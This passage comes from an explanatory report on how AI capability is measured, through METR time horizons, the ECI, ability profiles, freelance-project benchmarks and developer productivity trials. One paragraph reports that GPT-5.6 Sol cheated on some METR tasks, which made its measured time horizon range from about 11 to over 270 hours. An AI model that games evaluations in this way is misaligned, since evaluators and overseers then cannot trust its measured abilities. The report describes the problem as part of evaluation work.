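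METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the old and new estimates. The table adds time horizons for the same models calculated with Ho and colleagues' conversion formula, exp(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes.

| Model | Raw capability (*C*) | Horizon from the formula | METR, original tasks | METR, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min | 4 min |
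| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min | 60 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min | 101 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min | 214 min |

The two measures rank these models in the same order, but the formula gives Claude Opus 4 less than half the horizon that METR measured on the revised tasks. Part of this gap may reflect the strength of Claude models at coding, since METR's tasks are mostly software work. METR's estimates are also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 of about two to eight hours on the revised tasks.

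Changing the tasks also affected the apparent speed of progress. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although many of the tasks stayed the same. METR thinks the new set is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulties.

### How reliable are the human times?

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measurements of how long tasks take people are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. He calculates that the original tasks had about three successful human attempts each, many by the same people. METR found most of these people through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, so a slow worker could earn more despite the bonuses for success and speed. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out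 how to submit an answer.

People finish a task much faster when they know the project. When METR gave contractors some problems from its own software, the employees who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times faster. METR acknowledges that its task times are closer to those of a new employee or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. A model with an eight-hour time horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

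A common defence is that overestimating task times doesn't affect the measured rate of progress. If every task really takes a third as long as METR estimated, every model's time horizon falls by two-thirds, but the horizons still double as often. Witkin replies that the errors may be larger for longer tasks, where expertise saves more time. Suppose time horizons appear to grow from 1 minute to 256 minutes in four years. That is eight doublings, or one every six months. If the short tasks have accurate times but the long ones really take a quarter as long as recorded, horizons grew to only 64 minutes. Growth would still be exponential, but with six doublings, or one every eight months.

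The evidence so far supports METR's time horizon trend much better than it supports any particular number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in those times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could alter the doubling time.

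METR's tasks would not be typical of real work even if their times were accurate. They have clear instructions and definite success criteria, they don't involve other people, and a single mistake rarely ruins the whole task. In 2025 METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness", meaning how many of the complications of real work they had, and no model completed more than 30% of the messier half. METR also found that models do considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

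### The ceiling of METR's tests

Models have improved faster than METR could write long tasks. The January 2026 set contained 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, shows how uncertain this made one result. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

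Cheating can affect a model's score even more than the shortage of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

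### Where the intervals come from

The leading models' ECI scores have risen in a fairly straight line, while a chart of their time horizons curves sharply upwards. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon goes with about 6 percentage points more tasks completed, so steady gains in the share of tasks completed become exponential growth in the time horizon. Epoch AI likewise notes that when it launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Whether progress is steady or explosive depends on which axis shows equal steps of capability, and neither dataset can show which one does.

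The size of the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 depends on whether capability is measured on a linear or logarithmic scale. Lewis cites time horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, this gain of 426 minutes is greater than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds implausible for a minor model update. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

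Lewis admits that the example may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its estimate is very uncertain. With 80% time horizons, the step is only 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But the step from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 raises the same problem on both the 50% and 80% horizons, and its estimates are less uncertain.

A possible explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, which is how psychologists often model completion times. Lewis can recall a multiplication table answer almost at once, but might need weeks with a textbook to answer a question from a doctoral mathematics exam. A doctoral student could answer it far sooner, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If so, the exponential curve reflects how people's working times grow with difficulty, and the logarithm of the time horizon is closer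 to an even scale of capability.

Equal steps in the logarithm of human task time aren't quite equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with that logarithm. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

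The sizes of the gaps between ECI scores depend on the index's S-curve. With the logistic curve and a slope of 1, rising from 50% to 90% on a benchmark takes 2.2 units of capability, and rising from 90% to 99% takes 2.4, so the last 9 percentage points count for more than the previous 40. If scores instead rose in a straight line between 0% and 100%, the last 9 points would count for less than a quarter as much as the previous 40. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and it fitted the data about as well as the curve.

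Lewis acknowledges that this choice makes little difference to the overall trend. Replacing the models' ECI scores with their ranks gives a similar trend, because the two correlate at about 0.97. He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Researchers keep designing new benchmarks to separate the latest models. If progress slowed but each new benchmark separated models with smaller differences between them, scores on the newest benchmarks could keep rising as quickly as before. Researchers can use the ECI to distinguish such a slowdown from steady progress only by assuming that all the curves have the same shape. Without that assumption, the ECI gives only the order of the models. Lewis suspects that a change in benchmarks partly explains why progress seemed to speed up in 2024, on both the ECI and the time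 horizon.

School tests have a similar problem. When test-makers join tests for different ages into one scale, their choice of method can determine whether children appear to learn faster or slower as they get older. Human tests have far more data than the ECI, with hundreds of questions and thousands of people compared with about 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

Lizka Vaintrob, whose work Lewis draws on, compares benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretch some parts of the true range of ability and squeeze others. She doubts that combining many benchmarks removes the distortion, because their designers tend to choose similar kinds of task. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might be only as informative as three independent ones. She is less worried about time horizons, since hours are a natural unit. Lewis replies that hours are a natural unit of human working time,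 which has no fixed relation to capability. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* illustrates this with Claude Shannon, who took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen, who took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. The difference in time does not mean that Amundsen's feat was three-fifths as hard.

### Forecasting without true intervals

A forecaster can use a scale without knowing that its steps are equal. If the logarithm of the time horizon has risen in a straight line for years, the forecaster can extend the line and check the prediction against later models. One commenter on *The “Length” of “Horizons”* defends METR's measure by comparing it to scaling laws, which relate the size of a model's training to its errors in predicting text. Researchers found scaling laws useful without having a theory of why they hold.

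In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied a little under 20. Within weeks, METR had measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months earlier. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low. Rapid growth had continued, as the trend implied, but probably at a faster rate.

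The best evidence for the ECI is that it predicts results outside its own benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion formula on about 60% of the models with a METR time horizon and tested it on the rest. The ECI accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Both measures rise as models get newer, so part of this agreement is unsurprising. METR's tasks, like most of the benchmarks, are marked automatically, so the result can't show that the ECI predicts success at work that is hard to mark.

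METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that abilities that could speed up AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

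## Profiles of separate abilities and the choice of weights

A single capability score can rank one AI model above another without showing where either would fail. An ability profile shows this by scoring each ability separately. Researchers disagree about whether a profile just adds detail to the single score or whether the single score was a mistake from the start.

### The case against a single line

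*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), argues that no single scale of intelligence exists on which every mind can be placed. Many forecasts assume such a scale, with a chess program near the bottom as "narrow AI", artificial general intelligence (AGI) level with people, and superintelligence far above them. A chart of intelligence growing exponentially also needs this scale as its vertical axis. The paper defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but it rejects adding up performance across environments. There are too many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort them into types and weight them. Someone could choose weights and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible set of weights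 would give a very different number.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence *familiar* to the extent that it thinks or behaves as people do. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and AI is less familiar than either. A *strange* intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people rarely show. Image-recognition software, for example, can identify objects under a huge range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors, which critics often take as proof that the software understands nothing, to optical illusions. Illusions also lead people to make ridiculous mistakes, but nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence. People also need a suitable environment to function, and can no more act at the bottom of the sea than a language model can on a server without power.

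The argument counts against both sceptics who call a system generally unintelligent because of one absurd mistake and enthusiasts who call it generally able because of a high IQ score.

However, even with arbitrary weights, a system that is at least as good as another at everything scores at least as high. The choice of weights can change the ranking only when each system is better at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that people and AI will each remain better at some things for as long as the two are built differently. This is less often true of this year's AI models and those of three years ago, because successive generations have improved at nearly everything. Their argument is therefore stronger against the phrase "human-level AI" than against a ranking of models.

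### The realist reply

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum of views among AI researchers. *Realists* hold that intelligence is one universal capacity, which brains and machines approximate to different degrees. *Pluralists* think there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and environment, with no common standard for comparing them.

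Desert ants illustrate the dispute between pluralists and realists. An ant finds its way home by tracking the direction and distance it has travelled. This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. Pluralists conclude that there is no single best way to navigate. Realists reply that ants and people use different methods to solve the same abstract problem of planning a route under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the mind of the person describing it.

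If pluralists count every strategy that suits its environment as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists instead compare narrower properties, such as how efficient a system is or how dangerous it is to others.

Realists and pluralists also interpret the same results differently. When larger models improve at many tasks at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at the tests people have written. When a model plans badly, realists expect more training to fix it, while pluralists suspect a basic mismatch with human thinking. A researcher can combine the views, for instance by believing in one underlying capacity but testing each ability separately because no good universal test exists.

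If one capacity underlies the differences between systems, improving it should raise the weak abilities along with the strong ones. This prediction is the useful part of the dispute for forecasters, and checking it requires a profile of each system's separate abilities.

### Ten domains and an AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the hierarchy of abilities behind most modern IQ tests. Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. These are the scores they gave in October 2025:

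| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A person grades the model on many small tasks adapted from tests for people, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could reach different totals. Both models read, write and calculate quickly, but they get only 3 points for speed because several of the other speed tests involve images, sounds or a mouse pointer. Both score zero for long-term memory storage, which means that neither could learn something in one conversation and recall it days later.

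GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The size of GPT-5's lead does depend on the weights, because the score rose from 4 to 10 in mathematics but did not change in memory retrieval. Seven domains improved together, as a realist would expect, but memory storage did not improve despite large gains in reasoning and mathematics.

Leaving an ability off the list gives it a weight of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives sensory and motor ability half of its score for generality, with four kinds of reasoning sharing the other half. A system that reasoned perfectly but scored zero for sensing and moving would get 0.5 out of 1 on that score. On Hendrycks and colleagues'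 score, it would lose points for being unable to see or hear, but not for being unable to move or sense touch.

### A profile without a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, avoids a total score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Legg, a co-author, had earlier helped to define intelligence as a single sum.

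One proposal is to give the same private tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system's score for each faculty is the percentage of those adults it beats. The only profiles published with the proposal are of imaginary systems, because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including attention and learning. Percentiles also can't show further progress once a system beats everyone in the sample.

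Weights are still needed without a total. The score for memory has to combine results from many memory tasks, and Burnell and colleagues leave open how to do that. The list of faculties is also a choice. Burnell and colleagues list social cognition separately and leave out speed, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social cognition over several domains and count speed as a tenth of the total.

The two groups also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including any built-in tools, though they admit that testing a system with internet search reveals little about its memory for historical facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and give the example of feeding a model an entire set of documents every time because it can't remember them. A measure of how well a system achieves goals should count workarounds that succeed.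 Knowing about the underlying weakness still helps, because feeding in whole sets of documents comes to require a lot of computation and eventually fails on projects that need weeks of accumulated knowledge.

### What happens when the scores are combined

Imagine that systems A and B have scores out of 10 for the same three abilities. A has (9, 9, 1) and B has (6, 6, 6). The winner depends on the kind of average:

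| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (sum ÷ 3) | 6.3 | 6 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 4.3 | 6 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 6 |

Weights can also change which one ranks higher. A has a higher arithmetic mean than B when all three abilities count equally, but a lower one if the third ability counts for more than 37.5% of the total.

The right average depends on how the abilities combine to achieve the goal. Each score can be read as the number of times out of ten that the system succeeds at a job needing that ability. If a client has three unrelated jobs, one for each ability, A will finish 1.9 of them on average and B will finish 1.8. The arithmetic mean suits this case because success at one job is worth the same whatever happens to the others. If the jobs are three stages of one project, and failure at any stage ruins it, the chances multiply. A then completes the project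 8% of the time and B 22%, so the geometric mean ranks them correctly. On a production line, where the slowest stage limits output, only the lowest score matters. If the goal needs one outstanding ability, such as proving a very hard theorem, the highest score matters most and B's even scores don't help.

Cooperation changes the answer again, because a severe weakness matters much less when a colleague or a tool can cover it. If A does the first two stages of the project and hands the third to B, they succeed 49% of the time, far more often than either does alone.

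In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme began calculating its Human Development Index as the geometric mean of a country's scores for health, education and income, instead of the arithmetic mean. Under the arithmetic mean, a gain in one score could make up for an equal loss in another, however low the other already was. Under the geometric mean, the official weights are still equal, but a small gain raises the index most when it is in the country's lowest score. For Benin, an extra 0.01 on any of the three scores would add 0.0033 to the index under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, it adds 0.0043 if it is for education, Benin's lowest score, but only 0.0027 if it is for health, its highest.

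### Applying stricter averages to AI

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed and 0% for long-term memory would still earn nine points towards AGI for its speed. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with a kind of amnesia could still reach a total of 90%, so they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) recalculated the totals with stricter averages. GPT-5 scores 58 on the arithmetic mean (a point higher than in the original), 16 on the geometric mean and 0 on the harmonic mean. Fourati prefers to average the results over a range of means from the harmonic to the arithmetic, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7.

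The figure of 16 depends heavily on the treatment of a single zero score. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. With 1% in its place, the geometric mean would be about 39. If a model fails every memory task in a short test, we can't tell from the result whether its true ability is zero or 1%.

The geometric mean also needs a scale with a true zero. Adding 20 points to every score in the earlier example gives A (29, 29, 21) and B (26, 26, 26), and A then scores slightly higher than B on the geometric mean as well. This is a serious problem for AI capability scores, whose zero points are usually arbitrary.

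Strict averages can also produce sudden jumps. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and matches GPT-5 on the other nine abilities. The arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 54. Whether this jump reflected a real gain in the ability to achieve goals would depend on how many valuable goals GPT-5 had been unable to achieve because of its poor memory.

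In support of the stricter measure, Fourati compares GPT-5's scores with its results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning. Versions of the model scored about 10% and 18% on that test, which is closer to the stricter measure's 24 than to the arithmetic mean of 58. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other, and an easier reasoning test would have favoured the arithmetic mean.

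### Matching abilities to the demands of a task

Another way to use a profile is to leave the scores separate and compare them with what a particular task requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rate questions and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with a written description and three examples for every level.

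GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half of the questions right, leaving out questions that are more demanding on another scale. This is the same idea as a 50% time horizon, applied to 18 scales instead of one. Unlike an ECI score, the result doesn't change when researchers add other models to the data.

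In the preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) facing a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure because the task needs 4 of the second ability and the system has only 2. Comparing averages would suggest success, because the system's mean ability is 2.25 and the task's mean demand is 1.25.

Real results show the same effect. A small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of easy mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. The difference in how much reasoning the two tests require is enough to explain this gap. But the model also scored slightly lower on GPQA, a science test, than on the easy version of OlymMATH (59.1% against 61.8%), although GPQA requires less reasoning and much more scientific knowledge.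 Ranking these two tests by reasoning difficulty alone would have wrongly predicted a higher score on GPQA.

Across 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics. They were also better at working out what people are thinking, although only about 300 questions tested this ability.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate program for each model to predict, from a question's ratings, whether the model would answer it correctly. They scored each program by how often it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The programs averaged 0.84 on questions similar to those in their training, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions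 did as well on questions similar to those in its training, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's project summary, *ADeLe*, reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o were about 88% accurate on new tasks. In the preprint, the score for GPT-4o on the scale just described is 0.88 for familiar tasks and 0.85 for new ones. The 88% is therefore probably not the share of questions that the program predicted correctly.

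Predicting from a model's average score on a benchmark gets only 0.5 on this measure, since every question is given the same chance of success. This is a weak baseline. One ability score, combined with one difficulty rating for each question, would also do better than 0.5, so much of the advantage may come from rating the questions rather than from having 18 abilities. Six of the scales predicted about as well as all of them.

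### Splitting the ECI into four

A better test of whether several abilities are needed is to fit statistical models with one ability and with several to the same data. Researchers did this in 2026 with an extended version of the ECI that included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. A single score fits this mix of people and AI models badly, because most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

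The extended version estimates four abilities for every model and group, and each benchmark has its own weight for each ability. The weights come from the data, so nobody has to choose one set for all purposes. The method is Bayesian and produces a range of plausible values for each ability rather than one estimate. It was much better than a single-ability version at predicting scores that the researchers had held back.

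The four abilities that emerged were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work on long tasks, and answering the simpler questions found in older benchmarks. In late August 2026, the leading models scored above every human group in science, though these tests mostly reward wide recall. Skilled people without special training got 22% on one four-option science test, below the 25% expected from guessing. In puzzle-solving, the models were probably above the average person but still below the experts. On long tasks, they had roughly caught up with skilled generalists. The comparison on older benchmarks means little because nobody had run those benchmarks on recent models.

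These positions are less certain than the order of models on a single index. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and when the researchers first repeated the calculation, the runs split between two sets of abilities. To get a stable answer, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people much lower on long tasks, which would mean that the leading models were about to overtake the best human groups. The results also depend on the form of the statistical model, which lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, as an arithmetic mean does. A version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once did not give a stable answer.

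### When a profile predicts better than one score

A profile helps most when the systems being compared have different strengths and the new task relies heavily on one of them. Both conditions hold when an employer decides whether an AI model could take over a particular job from a person, since the model may know far more than the person but be much worse at remembering last week's instructions. The employer also needs to know which abilities the job demands, because otherwise ten separate scores predict performance no better than their average.

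A single score is usually good enough for comparing successive generations of models on a broad mixture of tasks, and it may even be better than a profile. Each ability in a profile is estimated from fewer test results than the overall score, so its errors are larger. With only a handful of results per model, an apparent weakness in one ability may be due to chance on one benchmark.

Most of the evidence that profiles predict well concerns performance on other test questions, which have clear answers. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long projects, and one with little social understanding to do badly at tasks that involve people, but they say researchers have yet to demonstrate such links. They recommend testing a system on the actual work before deploying it.

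## Measuring what gets done: paid work, productivity and economic output

A firm can test an AI model on its own work, without guessing which abilities the work requires, by checking whether the client accepted the result, how long the job took and how much money it made. Output measures apply the same idea to single projects, workers and whole countries. The wider measures capture more of the results people care about, but they also depend on more things besides the AI.

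| What researchers observe | Typical figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A project | Share of projects a client would accept | Work that depends on clients and colleagues |
| A worker | Hours per task, with and without AI | Whether the task was worth doing |
| An economy | National production, in total or per hour | Unpaid benefits, many harms, and who gains |

### Paid freelance projects

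Freelance work is fairly easy to turn into a test, because clients describe each project in writing and pay for it separately. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents (AI models that can carry out a job on a computer) on 240 projects. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork. The work includes architecture, game development, product design, video and data analysis. Each project has a brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train their models on them.

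Software can't yet mark such varied work, so three people compare the AI's version with the professional's, spending about 11 minutes on each comparison. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, passed on six projects, a rate of 2.5%. Nearly half of all the agents' work was of poor quality, and over a third was incomplete, such as an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes. The agents did best at audio editing, image-making, report writing and interactive charts.

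Thirteen months later the best score was 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 achieved this score at its high-effort setting, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

The graders' judgement matters more when the AI's success rate is 41% than it did at 2.5%. In 2025 the graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work was bad, and two graders who each passed 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success, which protects against false passes. They expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

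The weights matter here, as they do for ability profiles. Grok 4 had a higher automation rate than GPT-5 in 2025, with five completed projects to GPT-5's four, but GPT-5's projects were worth more at the freelancers' prices ($1,180 compared with $858). Manus ranked first on both measures, with projects worth $1,720. That was 1.2% of the value of the whole set, because the agents mostly succeeded at cheaper projects.

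Mazeika and colleagues also report *autoflation*, the percentage fall in the cost of completing the whole set of projects when each is done by the cheapest human or AI able to do it. Suppose people charge $100 for one project and $900 for another, and an AI can do only the first, for $5. The automation rate is 50%, but autoflation is only 9.5%, because the total cost falls from $1,000 to $905.

A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI could take over 41.3% of freelance work, because the projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They exclude physical work and anything that requires talking to a client or working in a team, such as tutoring or project management. A client must also judge which results are good enough, with no professional's version to compare them to.

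Suppose a client has ten projects that freelancers would do for $200 each, and tries an AI on every project first. Each attempt costs $10 for the AI and $30 of the client's time to check the result. If four succeed, the client spends $400 on the attempts and $1,200 on freelancers for the other six projects. The total is $1,600 instead of $2,000, so automating 40% of the projects saves 20%. If only one succeeds, the total is $2,200, which is more than the client would have spent without the AI.

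The same generation of models did much better on OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, also from 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations set tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's answers with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Mazeika and colleagues describe the models as near human parity on these tasks, which include writing, web search and administrative work.

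The two results are compatible because the benchmarks test different things. A model might write an architect's letter to a client as well as the architect would and still produce a floor plan that doesn't match the client's sketch. GDPval is therefore better evidence of how useful a model could be as an assistant, and the Remote Labor Index of whether someone could hand it an entire project.

### Developers with and without AI

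Neither benchmark measures how much AI helps a person who does the rest of the job. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 to test this. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on large software projects they knew well. The tasks took about two hours on average. For each task, METR randomly chose, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

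The developers had to define the tasks before the coin toss, which avoids a weakness of earlier field studies. Those studies had found gains of 14 to 51% by counting things such as lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can increase both without getting more done, by writing longer code or by splitting a change into several parts. Becker and colleagues instead calculated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

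The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economists and machine-learning experts had expected cuts of nearly 40%. Even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown applies to a narrow case. These developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects had strict quality standards. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and only 44% had previously used Cursor, the main code editor in the trial. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't show that AI is useless elsewhere or that later models won't help. The developers' mistaken impression matters more widely, because many estimates of AI's benefits come from asking people who use it.

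METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the original group's time by 18% and the new group's by 4%. The confidence interval runs from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the original group and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new group, so both intervals include zero.

METR considers the new results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. Lower pay, now $50 an hour, probably made participants choosier.

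This kind of selection can hide most of a gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 26%, but the trial would measure only 10% if the developer kept those two out of it. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before. But the trial gives only very weak evidence of how much more.

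### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an exact figure for time saved would not show how much more a worker achieves, because people change what they do when some tasks become quicker. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who, before AI, spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four program changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a program change, so the engineer writes four documents and eight program changes.

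There are two ways to calculate the gain in speed:

- The old day's work took 8 hours and would now take 6, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours before and now takes 8, a gain of 50%.

The first calculation leaves out the benefit of shifting effort towards what AI does well. The second counts the extra program changes as if they had been worth the time they used to take. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two if the engineer divides the day sensibly. For example, if the value of a day's work is the square root of documents × changes, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, or by 41%.

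The range widens as AI improves. In METR's second example, AI cuts the time for a program change from five hours to one. The gain is 67% on the old work and 200% on the new work, while value rises by 124%. METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive data display that would once have taken days, although the project hardly needs it.

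Workers report larger gains in speed than in value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median reported gain in speed was threefold. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

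Analyzing work records avoids relying on memory but has similar problems. METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for tasks that seven employees had done with Claude. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a rough upper limit on the real productivity gain.

In 2025 Tamkin and McCrory applied such figures to a whole economy and estimated that Claude raises overall productivity by roughly 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for kinds of task that make up about 11% of the economy's work, weighted by wages, and that it makes those tasks about five times as fast. The productivity gain is approximately 0.11 × ln 5. METR objects that the fivefold speed applies to the requests people choose to give Claude, which are probably the ones it handles best. A translator might use Claude for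 routine paragraphs and spend as long as before on the difficult ones.

### What national statistics count

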